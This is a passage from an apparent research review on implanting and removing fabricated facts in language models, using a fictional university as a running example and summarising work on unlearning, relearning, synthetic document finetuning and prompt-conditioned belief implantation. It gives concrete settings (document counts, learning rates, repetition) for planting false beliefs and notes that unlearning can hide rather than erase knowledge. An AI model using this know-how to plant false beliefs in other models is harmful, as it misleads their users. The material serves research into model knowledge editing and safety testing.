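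A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares all the unlearned model's ratios with those of the copy. Its *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this *p*-value the forget quality and take values below 0.05 as a sign that the unlearning failed. The test also detects unlearning that has gone too far, because a model that assigns the right answer a suspiciously low probability has different ratios from a model that never learned the answer.

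The *p*-value depends on the number of questions, which is 40 for two authors and 400 for twenty, so the same difference can pass in one version of the task and fail in another. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) found the *p*-value so sensitive, and often so low, that it hindered comparisons between methods.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the answers about the forgotten authors less probable.
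- Gradient difference does the same but also trains the model normally on the authors it should keep.
- KL minimisation replaces that normal training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about those authors.
- Preference optimisation trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer", or one of about a hundred variants, to questions about the forgotten authors.

None of the unlearning methods worked well. With two authors to forget, no method reached a *p*-value of 0.05, even after ten passes through the questions. With more authors, some models reached that threshold but were barely usable. One answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running". In a typical run, the damage was worst for the other invented authors, smaller for real authors and slight for general facts. Unlearning Harrowmere might therefore harm the model's answers about other universities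 more than its answers about cooking.

Newer methods score far better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task. But a test run right after unlearning cannot show whether further training will bring the facts back.

### When forgotten facts return

Fabricated facts often come back after further training removes them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten fictional authors from the TOFU dataset. They then looked at questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name (for example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti). With enough unlearning, the model stopped giving the names.

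The team then trained the model on two kinds of harmless questions. Some asked for other details about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The others asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first kind recovered none of the answers, while training on the second brought forgotten names back within a few updates. This is surprising because the first kind mentions the names.

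Yoon and colleagues trace this to the template that all the answers shared, "The full name of the author … is". Unlearning suppressed the template more strongly than the name that followed it. Training on other authors' names restored the template, and the forgotten names came back with it. If a developer made a model unlearn the sentence "Harrowmere University opened in 1921", later training on the opening dates of real universities might bring 1921 back, even if that training never mentioned Harrowmere.

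Rewording the questions before unlearning helps. When GPT-4o rephrased them in many ways before unlearning by gradient ascent, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The model also retained more about the remaining authors, with its answers overlapping the correct ones by 41 percent instead of 10. This is still a heavy loss, because the model had answered nearly all of those questions correctly before unlearning.

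Training a model to refuse was more fragile than trying to remove the knowledge. Results in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) suggest why. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer one reply to another, mostly stopped giving the answers they were meant to forget but still retained them. On TOFU, their replies overlapped with those answers by only 36 to 38 percent, but the answers still had a length-adjusted probability of 84 percent. With methods based on gradient ascent, that probability was about 9 or 10 percent.

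Further training can revive unlearned material about known fiction and real subjects, as well as invented authors. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. When they ran similar tests with equal amounts of training, meaningless filler text revived answers about Harry Potter about as well as related text did. They also cite Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearned answers to business questions returned after training on other fields, such as chemistry.

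A returning fact doesn't always prove that the model had kept it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and gave the same further training to a model that had never learned the forgotten facts. That model produced some of them too, presumably by working them out from related facts. The full name of an invented author is very hard to work out, so this objection barely weakens Yoon and colleagues' result. But a model could easily guess that Harrowmere is in Hull if it knew that the university taught marine engineering and stood near the Humber. A developer testing whether a correction has failed should therefore give the same extra training to a model never exposed to the false fact.

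### Does removal take more than insertion?

These experiments suggest that further training does not always remove a fabricated fact. TOFU taught a model about fictional authors in five passes, and ten passes of unlearning did not remove two of those authors. In Outlandish, a false fact presented ten times left traces that survived 10,000 steps of other training.

But the comparison is unfair, because learning and forgetting are judged by different standards. Maini and colleagues counted an author as learned once the model could answer questions about them, but as forgotten only if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never been trained on that author. If forgetting only meant no longer giving the answer, 50 steps would have been enough in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Fading is also a poor comparison, because training on unrelated text is not an attempt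 to remove anything.

To compare implanting a fact with removing it fairly, a developer could use the same measure and training settings for both. They could count how many documents it takes to raise the belief rate for Harrowmere to 80 percent, and then how many true documents it takes to return the rate to that of a model never trained on the claim. For reference, Sutradhar and Roger generated 10,000 documents to implant a single fact by ordinary SDF.

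A third count would show whether the correction had removed the belief. The developer would train the corrected model on the original false documents again and count how many it needed to recover the belief. If a new model needs 10,000 documents to believe in Harrowmere and the corrected one needs only 500, the correction has mostly hidden the belief. By this standard, the removals in Yoon and colleagues' first experiment were shallow, because a few updates undid them without using any of the forgotten answers.

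Stopping a model from stating a fact seems to take little compute, but returning it to the condition of a model that never learned the fact seems to take much more. Neither TOFU nor Outlandish tested whether training on true documents takes less compute than unlearning.

### Silence is not disbelief

Even perfect unlearning would not teach a model that Harrowmere is imaginary. Under TOFU, unlearning succeeds when the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forgotten authors. A private person who wants to be removed from a model would ask for exactly that, but a school-leaver choosing a university needs the model to say that Harrowmere does not exist.

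Nutter and colleagues' cloze readings showed that a model can assign some probability to a name being real even if the name never appeared in its training data. If unlearning returned Harrowmere's probability to that level, the model might respond to the school-leaver that it has no information about the university's fees. The school-leaver could reasonably conclude that Harrowmere is small or new, and keep looking for the application form.

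A trained "I do not know" can be worse, because it may hide a belief that still shapes the model's answers to indirect questions. TOFU can't detect such a belief, because it measures whether a model recalls details about its fictitious authors, not whether the model believes they are real. At least one TOFU answer states that its author is invented, beginning "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City". A model that forgot this answer completely would lose the word "fictitious" along with the name.

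The same conflict would arise with Harrowmere. To warn a user that the university is a hoax, the model has to recognise the name and connect it with the hoax. Unlearning everything about Harrowmere would remove that connection, so a developer using both methods should unlearn the invented details first and teach the denial afterwards. The developer should then run another round of ordinary training before the final test, which should include questions about real universities in the same form as the ones the model unlearned.

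A model that forgets a false fact about a story must still learn the correct one to answer readers' questions. In the novel, a shipowner's widow founded Harrowmere. If a model has forgotten its false belief that a bishop did but never learned about the widow, it still can't tell a reader who the founder was.

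## Do links to real things make a fabrication harder to correct?

Most fabrications mix made-up things with real ones. Documents about Harrowmere University could place it in Hull, quote the BBC on its new library, or compare it with the University of Hull. A model has already learned a lot about these real things, and that knowledge could support the fabrication or help remove it.

### Four kinds of link

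The fictional entity may resemble a real one in name or description. The name "Harrowmere" begins like "Harrow School", and the description "a university near the Humber" fits the University of Hull. If a model fills the gaps in its information about Harrowmere with facts about the real university, there are more false beliefs for a denial to correct. Resemblance could also help, because the model may assume the unfamiliar name is a mistake and answer about the real university. Whoever corrects the model can also name a real place that the user might have meant.

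Documents may cite real people or institutions to support a fabrication. If models give more weight to reputable sources, a false claim attributed to the BBC will be harder to correct. The same weighting could also help a correction that quotes the BBC calling Harrowmere a hoax.

A fabricated claim may fit what the model already knows. A university in a port is likely to teach marine engineering, so the correction is the only evidence against the claim that it does. Fit helps a correction mainly when it replaces one ordinary detail with another, such as 1921 with 1874, because the new detail is just as easy to accept.

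A claim may also contradict a known fact about a real-world counterpart. If the documents call Harrowmere the only university in Hull, a correction can point out that the University of Hull exists. But a surprising claim may be slow to fade, as in the Outlandish experiments.

One sentence can contain several of these links. "According to the BBC, Harrowmere is the only university in Hull" cites a real institution and contradicts a real fact, so if the claim were unusually hard to correct in a model, it would be unclear which link was responsible. One link also doesn't imply another. MakeMake II, the dwarf planet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, has almost the same name as a real one, Makemake, but they classed the claim about it as egregiously false.

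### How familiarity protects an answer

These links depend on what the model already knows, so it helps to measure how firmly a model holds its answers about different entities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, devised a score for this. They take a piece of context *c*, such as a sentence placed before a question *q* about an entity, and measure how much it changes the probabilities of the possible answers *a*:

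ψ(*c*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) · log( *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) )

The sum is over all answers, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is an answer's probability averaged over the contexts. This persuasion score is 0 if the context makes no difference. The susceptibility score of the entity is the average persuasion score,

χ = Σ *p*(*c*) · ψ(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of each context. It equals the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A high score means that the answer depends heavily on what the model has just read.

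Suppose half the contexts place a university in Hull and half in Bristol. When asked about Harrowmere, which it has never met, the model gives the city in the context a probability of 0.9 and the other city 0.1. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty is 0.693 before the context is known and 0.325 afterwards, so

χ = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368

For the University of Hull, the model might give "Hull" a probability of 0.99 after a context that names Hull and 0.89 after one that names Bristol. The score is then only about 0.026 because the false context barely changes the answer.

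Du and colleagues computed these scores for Pythia, an older family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of 122 question types, they took 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, from the fact database YAGO and had GPT-4 invent 50 more, such as a person named Udo König. In the one model they studied most closely, susceptibility was lower for entities that appeared more often in the training text and had more connections in YAGO. Invented entities should appear in neither the training text nor YAGO, so context should change answers about them the most.

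This helps a user correct a claim about Harrowmere that the model has only read in the conversation. But the score doesn't measure whether the model moves toward the truth or away from it, so a model that readily accepts "Harrowmere does not exist" may accept the opposite just as readily from the next message.

The wording of the correction also matters. For 95 to 100 percent of open question types, depending on the model, contexts that mentioned the entity were significantly more persuasive than contexts that did not. For yes-or-no questions, assertive contexts, such as those beginning with "Definitely", were more persuasive than less assertive ones. A user might therefore do better with a blunt denial that names Harrowmere than with a general warning about hoaxes. But the persuasion score predicts the model's final answer imperfectly. For 59 percent of open question types, but only 34 percent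 of yes-or-no types, contexts whose claim the model adopted scored significantly higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The yes-or-no types include questions about whether something exists.

An entity can also be familiar without being real. Du and colleagues point out that a model that has read about Harry Potter and Voldemort may still expect them to be enemies after a text in which they hug, though it would probably go by the text if the two characters were unknown. Familiar fictional entities may therefore resist new claims as real ones do. An invented entity could too, once a model has trained on thousands of documents about it. SDF makes Harrowmere familiar in this way, so we may learn little from the Pythia results about correcting a belief that SDF has put into the weights.

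Answers also depend on how strongly the model associates two entities. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 small models on the English Wikipedia after automatically labelling mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The labels made it possible to count how often two entities had appeared together in the text a model was trained on.

Researchers tested how firmly a model held a true fact by putting a false version in front of the question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit worked if the model continued with "Rome". In a model with a billion parameters, edits worked less often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps than when they had in ten or fewer. Facts were also easier to edit if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them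 during training.

Less predictably, the edit was also harder when the subject and the false answer had often appeared together in the model's training data. Perhaps a model trained on many texts that mention both France and Rome has already learned how they are actually related, and this knowledge interferes with the new claim.

All of these entities were real, and the edits replaced truths with falsehoods. If the pattern holds for an invented entity after SDF, the city the documents mention most often alongside Harrowmere would be the hardest to replace. Moving the university to another city the documents often mention would also be harder than moving it to one they never mention. The models were very small by 2026 standards, so larger ones might behave differently.

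### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Accepting a set of fictional claims can also affect a model's judgements about real things. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared known fiction with invented entities in this respect. They used statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean, and sorted them into four classes:

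- True statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India".
- False statements, such as one that places the Indonesian city of Palembang in the Dominican Republic.
- Fictional statements from books, films, games and other known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".
- Synthetic statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

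A program built the synthetic names from common pairs of letters. One set used pairs from the true and false statements, and the other used pairs from the fictional ones, which helps separate unfamiliarity from odd spelling. The team removed names that turned out to exist.

They then changed which statements counted as true and checked how this affected judgements about real things. In the prompting test, they placed 100 statements from one class before a true statement and asked whether the last statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model had called the statement true without the added text but no longer did so with it.

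In the probing test, a linear probe was fitted to each model's activations twice, first with only the true statements labelled as true, and then with one of the other classes also labelled as true. A retraction was a true statement that the first probe classed as true and the second did not. The model itself stayed the same in both tests.

The team tested 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the table, the two prompting columns give the median share of accepted true statements that the models retracted. The probing columns give the total number of retractions across all the models, out of 13,125 judgements for cities, 14,301 for drugs and 12,600 for words.

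| Statements added as true | Prompting, cities | Prompting, words | Probing, cities | Probing, drugs | Probing, words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, letter pairs from true and false statements | 51% | 49% | 97 | 384 | 522 |
| Synthetic, letter pairs from fiction | 53% | 67% | 112 | 396 | 586 |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% | 271 | 237 | 528 |
| Fictional, only those true in their story | 17% | 29% | 217 | 252 | 500 |

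After reading about invented places like Norminsk, a typical model retracted about half of the true city statements it had accepted, compared with about a quarter after reading about places from known fiction, like Bikini Bottom. The difference was less clear for drugs, perhaps because the fictional drugs and diseases were themselves obscure. In Llama 3.3 70B, the key words in the city statements had an average probability of 0.182 for known fiction and 0.021 for invented names. For the drug statements, the averages were much closer, at 0.064 and 0.034.

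Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements make a model's beliefs less stable, and they consider the two tests broadly consistent. The probing test supports this conclusion only weakly. Retractions were rare in that test, and for cities the order was reversed, with known fiction causing more than twice as many retractions as invented names. For comparison, the team also labelled random activations as true, which caused 389 retractions for drugs, about as many as the synthetic statements did.

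The prompting result also has a simpler possible explanation. After a hundred sentences about places that do not exist, a model may expect "neither true nor false" to be the right answer to the next question. Consistent with this, models often accepted fewer of the true statements they had previously rejected when the added statements were synthetic than when they were fictional. If this explanation is right, the added text mostly made the models less willing to answer "true", and their beliefs about real cities may not have changed. The team found a similar pattern with 20 or 50 added statements, but this does not rule out the explanation.

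In 10 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included some with ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is both a city in Ohio and the capital of Peru. In 15 models, they included rare or obscure terms. A true belief about a little-known place may therefore be fragile when a better-known place has the same name. The team calls this analysis exploratory, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, proposed these themes.

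None of this measures how hard it is to correct a fabrication, because the retracted statements were true and about real things. But it does show that a prompt discussing many invented universities, even one meant to warn against hoaxes, could make a model less willing to confirm that small real ones exist. Developers should test the model on real universities with the same prompt in place.

### Citing real people and institutions

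Slocum and colleagues tested whether a fabrication that cites the BBC is more convincing than one that cites an invented newspaper, because earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust documents that look reliable. They had Claude make three versions of the synthetic documents they normally used to implant facts, changing the sources as little as possible. One version replaced all the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another replaced them with believable fictional ones, and the third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility.

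The three versions implanted the facts equally well. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but this may have little to do with authority. The rewriting often made the documents more generic, and the drop was clearest when the model compared full descriptions of the true and false accounts, which are highly technical.

This may be because a model learns during training to predict a document's words regardless of who is speaking. The corpus was also large and consistent, and its repetition may have hidden a small advantage from real names. A single hoax article lacks this repetition, so its source might matter more.

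This experiment only tested implanting false facts. All the models learned one, but nobody then tried to correct the versions separately. Two beliefs that are equally strong at first could still respond differently to a correction.

The result does suggest that denying only a fabrication's link to a real institution may not correct it. Suppose a user tells the model that the BBC never reported on Harrowmere. If the documents would have produced the same belief without the BBC, the model may still believe that Harrowmere exists, so the user should deny that too. A developer also needs to correct the claim that the BBC reported on Harrowmere, because it is a false statement about a real institution and the model could keep it even after it stops treating the university as real.

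Real names might matter more when a model reads a correction than when it trains on the fabrication. That could be why the simulated web search worked better than Claude's arguments, but the two also differed in format and content. A cleaner test would give the model an identically worded correction twice, attributed once to a real encyclopedia and once to an invented one.

### Claims that fit and claims that clash

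How well a claim fits what a model already knows affects how well it can be implanted. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the plausibility of their 24 false facts by asking the model to rate each one from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), with 5 meaning false but conceivable. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one.

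The ratings predicted the success of SDF only weakly, while the probabilities explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests (*r*² near 0.6). A developer who wants to know how easily a model would adopt a claim about Harrowmere should therefore look at the probabilities of its answers rather than ask it how plausible the claim sounds.

Part of this relationship exists because the belief rate after SDF includes any belief the model had before training. With only 24 facts, the analysis can't fully separate prior belief from ease of learning.

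Unlike the experiment on sources, this line of work also challenged the beliefs after they were implanted, and the egregious falsehoods were the easiest to correct. So a plausible fabrication is both easier to implant and harder to argue away, at least for facts about real things.

Another experiment shows how fragile the least plausible beliefs are. Slocum and colleagues gave their SDF models a system prompt that restated the false fact. This slightly strengthened belief in the subtle facts and in the false accounts of events before the knowledge cutoff, but it significantly weakened belief in the egregious facts. Perhaps stating an egregious claim outright leads the model to compare it with what it learned about physics or history, whereas the belief had previously affected its answers less explicitly.

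A falsehood can be hard to correct even when it contradicts something the model has learned. The claim about Dustin Johnson and LIV Golf also contradicts the training data, but claims of this kind persisted under challenge much more than the egregious ones did. The model may have learned the truth less firmly in these cases, since the law of gravity appears in countless textbooks and exercises, but a golfer's contract appears in far fewer texts. This would match Gottesman and colleagues' finding that the facts most resistant to false replacement were those whose entities appeared together most often.

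If corrections work better when they draw on real facts that the model reliably produces, a correction to "Harrowmere is the only university in Hull" could cite the University of Hull, which many texts mention. Citing the opening date of a small local museum to contradict a fabrication would help much less, because the model may not reliably produce that date. A developer can test this in advance by asking the original model about the real fact in several wordings.

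The finding that models drop surprising claims when challenged may be compatible with the Outlandish result, even though such claims lasted longest there. The Outlandish experiments tested keyword recall, and a model could recall a strange claim for a long time and still reject it when challenged. Waiting for a fabrication to fade might therefore work better when it is mundane, and arguing against it when it is strange, but no experiment has compared the two methods on the same claims.

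### When the model puts the real thing back

A model's knowledge of real entities can also override a false text without any correction from a user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this as a fault in *Harmful Factuality*. Suppose a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher who asks a model for a summary needs to see the error, but the model may describe Confucius as Chinese without noting the change.

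The researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other entities in two ways. One method added random noise to the list of numbers that represents an entity in a small language model, then chose the word whose numbers were closest to the result. The other had a language model such as GPT-4o choose a different entity of the same type, for example replacing Albert Einstein with Isaac Newton. Other models then summarised or reworded the texts or answered questions about them. The researchers counted an output as a harmful correction if it contained the original entity but not the replacement.

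The table shows GPT-4o's summaries, in percent of all the replaced entities.

| Name in the summary | Replacement chosen by noise | Replacement chosen by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original only | 5.35 | 2.11 |
| Replacement only | 10.66 | 18.71 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 83.34 | 78.32 |

These rates look low because a summary leaves out most names. When at least one of the two names appeared, GPT-4o restored only the original name in 32 percent of cases with the noise method and 10 percent with the language-model method. This may be because the noise method can produce words that don't suit the sentence, while a language model's replacement usually reads naturally. A well-written fabrication might therefore escape this kind of automatic repair more often than a clumsy one.

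Larger models restored the original more often than smaller ones from the same family. In summaries of the texts altered by noise, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so 4.78 percent of the time, compared with 1.88 percent for one with a billion. Models were also more likely to restore entities central to the text. GPT-4o restored the original in 20.51 percent of cases for central entities, compared with 5.35 percent for all entities. The researchers suggest that larger models restore more because they know more, but their automatic check only detects which names are present, so it cannot confirm this.

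This tendency could help with a claim about a known counterpart. If a web page says the University of Hull is in Bristol, a model may still place it in Hull. The model has no equivalent fact for correcting a page about Harrowmere, unless it confuses the two universities. If it does, it might answer a school-leaver's question about Harrowmere with Hull's fees and address. A test that looked only for the invented details would count this answer as a success, even if the answer still treated Harrowmere as real.

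Some outputs that contained both names show this sort of confusion. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes treated two names for one thing as separate things, or mixed up different things with the same name. In one example, a text about George Washington crossing the Delaware led to a sentence about the city of Washington. Models also merged two distinct entities into one event. A correction for a look-alike name should therefore state the difference explicitly, for example by saying that the University of Hull is real, Harrowmere is not, and neither is another name for the other.

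Li and colleagues also found that instructing the model to use only the given text, and not its own knowledge, cut the rate of unwanted corrections roughly in half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When the text is a fabrication, the same instruction would make correction less likely, because the model would ignore knowledge that might expose the error. An operator who wants faithful summaries could ask the model to keep the text's claims but flag any that contradict its own knowledge, though the team did not test this.

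### Which links have faced a correction?

Researchers have tested only some of the links against anything like a correction, and nearly all of the evidence is about real things. In the table, "challenge" includes warnings, arguments and contrary statements in the prompt.

| Link | Effect on implanting | Effect under challenge or correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name or description resembles a real entity's | Not isolated | Indirect evidence only, from models that restore or confuse names |
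| Real people or institutions cited | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Fits what the model knows | Easier to implant | Harder to argue away |
| Contradicts a known fact | Harder to implant if the fact is basic knowledge | Easier to argue away if the model holds the fact firmly |

The evidence is strongest for fit, but the experiments challenged the fabrications only in conversation, so it remains unknown whether plausible ones also resist further training on true documents. Fit and contradiction are also hard to separate in these experiments, because the least plausible facts were the ones that contradicted the most established knowledge. A claim can lack support without contradicting anything, as with a small university that teaches only an invented science.

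An experiment on Harrowmere could test each kind of link separately. A developer would write one set of documents with no special link to anything real, then four variants that each add one link. The first would give the university a name similar to a real university's. The second would replace an invented newspaper with the BBC. The third would make the university's courses more typical of a port city, and the fourth would deny a well-known fact about the University of Hull.

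Before any correction, the developer should adjust the training until the belief rate is about the same in all five models. Otherwise, a variant that was easier to implant could seem harder to correct only because the belief started out stronger. The developer would then give all five models the same denial, first in conversation and then, in fresh copies, through further training. The developer would compare how much the belief persisted across the variants and test each model on facts about the University of Hull and the BBC, in case the denial had made its answers about them less accurate.

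## How much does the strength of the intervention matter?

A developer who wants a model to stop believing that the fictional Harrowmere University exists has to decide how strong to make the intervention. Training on a few hundred documents that deny the university exists might do nothing, while training on 40,000 might remove the belief but also damage the model's other answers. Anyone implanting the belief faces the same choice, and most of the measurements come from work on implanting beliefs.

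### What a developer can turn up

In training, a developer can change the number and variety of documents, their share of the training text, the number of steps, and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The developer can also scale a finished change, for example by doubling a LoRA correction or increasing α in the activation shift that Yang and Jia used.

Doubling one of these is not the same as doubling another. In the simplest form of training, the weights move by

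Δ*w* = −η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

where η is the learning rate, *n* is the number of steps and each *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest at that step. If the gradients stayed the same, doubling η would have the same effect as doubling *n*. But they shrink as the model learns. When the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If "1921" has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9, and once it reaches 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Extra steps on the same sentence therefore add less and less, whereas a higher learning rate enlarges every step from the start. Multiplying a finished change by two also doubles its side effects, and no further training follows to correct an overshoot.

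Slocum and colleagues varied several of these settings separately while implanting false facts, most of them about real things. They used 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the moderately plausible facts already scored highly on open and multiple-choice questions. More documents continued to raise scores for the egregious facts, as well as scores on the test that compares full descriptions of the true and false accounts.

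When the team kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from more distinct prompts, the model used the fact much more in indirect tasks, while its answers to direct questions hardly changed. A developer who measured only direct answers would therefore see little benefit from the added variety.

Repetition can partly replace new documents. For plausible facts, training many times on a much smaller set worked as well as training once on 40,000 documents, with the number of training steps fixed. For one egregious fact, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered the belief rate on open questions from 80 to 50 percent. Extra steps can also make up for a smaller adapter. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 did much worse than one of rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it was effective at implanting beliefs.

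### Training one model to accept any fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one, using a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They wanted to train a model to believe any fact placed in a tag in its system prompt, including facts it never saw in training. The model was meant for safety tests, where a researcher may need to try many false beliefs quickly.

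1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, split evenly across the four plausibility categories, and each had a true counterpart. Most are about real things, but the subtle ones often include an invented theorem or effect, and one after-cutoff fact announces a "chrono force".
2. Other models wrote documents that assumed each fact was true, as in ordinary SDF.
3. Each training example began with a tag containing the fact, followed by one document about it. The model learned to predict only the document, so it learned to write as if whatever was in the tag were true.
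4. Some examples had a true fact in the tag, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. Others were ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and the original model's answers served as the target.

To measure the effect of scale, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 100 and 10,000 facts, with 100 documents for each fact. They then put 100 unseen facts in the tag, one at a time, and asked simple questions about each. The belief rate was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Within that training range, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1 to the belief rate, so doubling the number added only about 0.03.

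Longer training, rather than the number of facts, may account for some of the gain. Each fact came with 100 documents and training made one pass through them, so the largest run had 100 times as many documents and training steps as the smallest.

The 0.86 probably includes answers in which the model names the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger report about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 when they count only answers in which it never does so. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about 0.9 with 1,000 facts but no more than 0.2 by the stricter count, because it mostly followed the tag openly. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. With false claims from two public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan", the stricter rate for Qwen3-8B was lower, rising from about 0.16 after 100 facts to 0.6 after 4,000.

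In a separate test, the model was trained on 40 false facts, and the number of documents for each was varied. The table gives belief rates for 80 facts the model was not trained on.

| Documents per training fact | Acts on the unseen fact | Acts on it without citing the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

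Increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 improved results only slightly. But the test measures how well the model learned to trust the tag, not how firmly it learned the 40 facts, so this does not mean that 100 documents are enough to implant Harrowmere. Slocum and colleagues' range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is a better guide for learning one particular fact, though it comes from a larger model.

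The learning rate affected whether the model believed the facts when the tag was absent. Sutradhar and Roger tried rates of 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With the fact in the tag, all three gave the same belief rate within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest learning rate but rose at both higher ones. The stronger training had apparently put the facts themselves into the weights. A test that always included the tag would have missed this. When the training mix contained only documents and no ordinary requests, belief without the tag was 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones.

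Prompt-conditioned SDF resisted challenges better than a plain prompt but worse than ordinary SDF on 10,000 documents about a single fact. After a user had objected twice, the original model with a plain prompt still asserted the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the prompt-conditioned model and 55 percent after the extra stage of reinforcement learning. Ordinary SDF also did better on questions that assumed the truth, such as which ferry is best for viewing New York's skyline from the Atlantic, when the model should place the city in the Himalayas. This is probably because ordinary SDF trains in thousands of supporting details, while the tag supplies one sentence and doesn't change what the model knows about the subject.

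After-cutoff facts, the category closest to Harrowmere, were a weak point throughout. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the text it had been given. It might tell a school-leaver that Harrowmere exists "according to the provided facts". Such a belief would be easy to correct by deleting the tag, as long as training had not also stored the belief in the weights. A developer could also put "Harrowmere University does not exist" in the tag of a model that already believed in Harrowmere. The tag can override a model's knowledge of Canada's capital, so it might override an SDF belief too, but Sutradhar and Roger did not try this.

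### True and false statements in one training mix

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) came closer to testing a fabrication against its correction by training models on true and false versions of the same facts at once. The facts are about real things. In the false versions, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and the capital of France is Marseille. They turned 52 such pairs into news items, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other texts, and used these to train four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for about 12,000 steps. They varied only the share of texts that gave the false version.

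| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent as the amount of false text increased. The additional text therefore mainly replaced correct answers with the false ones, and did not make the models much less definite.

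When true and false texts were equally common, roughly a third to a half of the answers were true. True answers generally outnumbered false ones, presumably because the models had already learned the facts. A model would have learned nothing beforehand about an invented university, so equal numbers of true and false texts might produce true and false answers about equally often. When only one text in ten was true, the models gave the false answer about as often as when none was, so a heavily outnumbered correction may achieve very little. These percentages do not apply to ordinary training text, because the corpus contained only the test facts, whereas a claim about Harrowmere would be a tiny fraction of a web crawl.

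To follow the change during training, Churina and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the two answers to a question *x*:

ΔLL = log *p*(true answer | *x*) − log *p*(false answer | *x*)

Preferences tended to stay level for a long time and then flip quickly. With only false texts, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. If corrections work the same way, one that has had no effect after 500 steps may still succeed after 1,000. But the scoring may explain part of the abruptness. A negative ΔLL means that the model prefers the false answer, so a gradual decline counts as no change until ΔLL passes zero.

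They also measured the model's preference between the true and false answers at each layer by applying the model's output step to that layer's activations. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, false preferences were concentrated in layers 25 to 36 when at least half the texts were false. At the last layer, the true answer scored on average 1.5 lower than the false one with 50 percent false texts, 4.5 lower with 90 percent and 7.3 lower with 100 percent. On one question, the model favoured "cheetah" as the fastest animal until around layer 26, then switched to "tiger". On others, it switched to the false answer much earlier, in one case by layer 9.

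This differs from Meng and colleagues' finding that a middle layer mattered most for recalling a fact, but both findings could be true of the same model. Meng and colleagues examined the last token of the subject's name, while Churina and colleagues looked at the end of the question, where the information arrives later.

Churina and colleagues then tested whether changing the model's activations could undo the false preference. They ran a question through the model trained on false texts, replaced its activations at one layer and the last token with those of a clean copy, and ran the remaining layers. At best, this patching restored the preference for the true answer in 56.8 percent of cases. It worked best in the late layers, and patching three neighbouring layers was not consistently better than patching one. The method has little practical use as a correction, because a developer who has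 the clean copy could run that instead.

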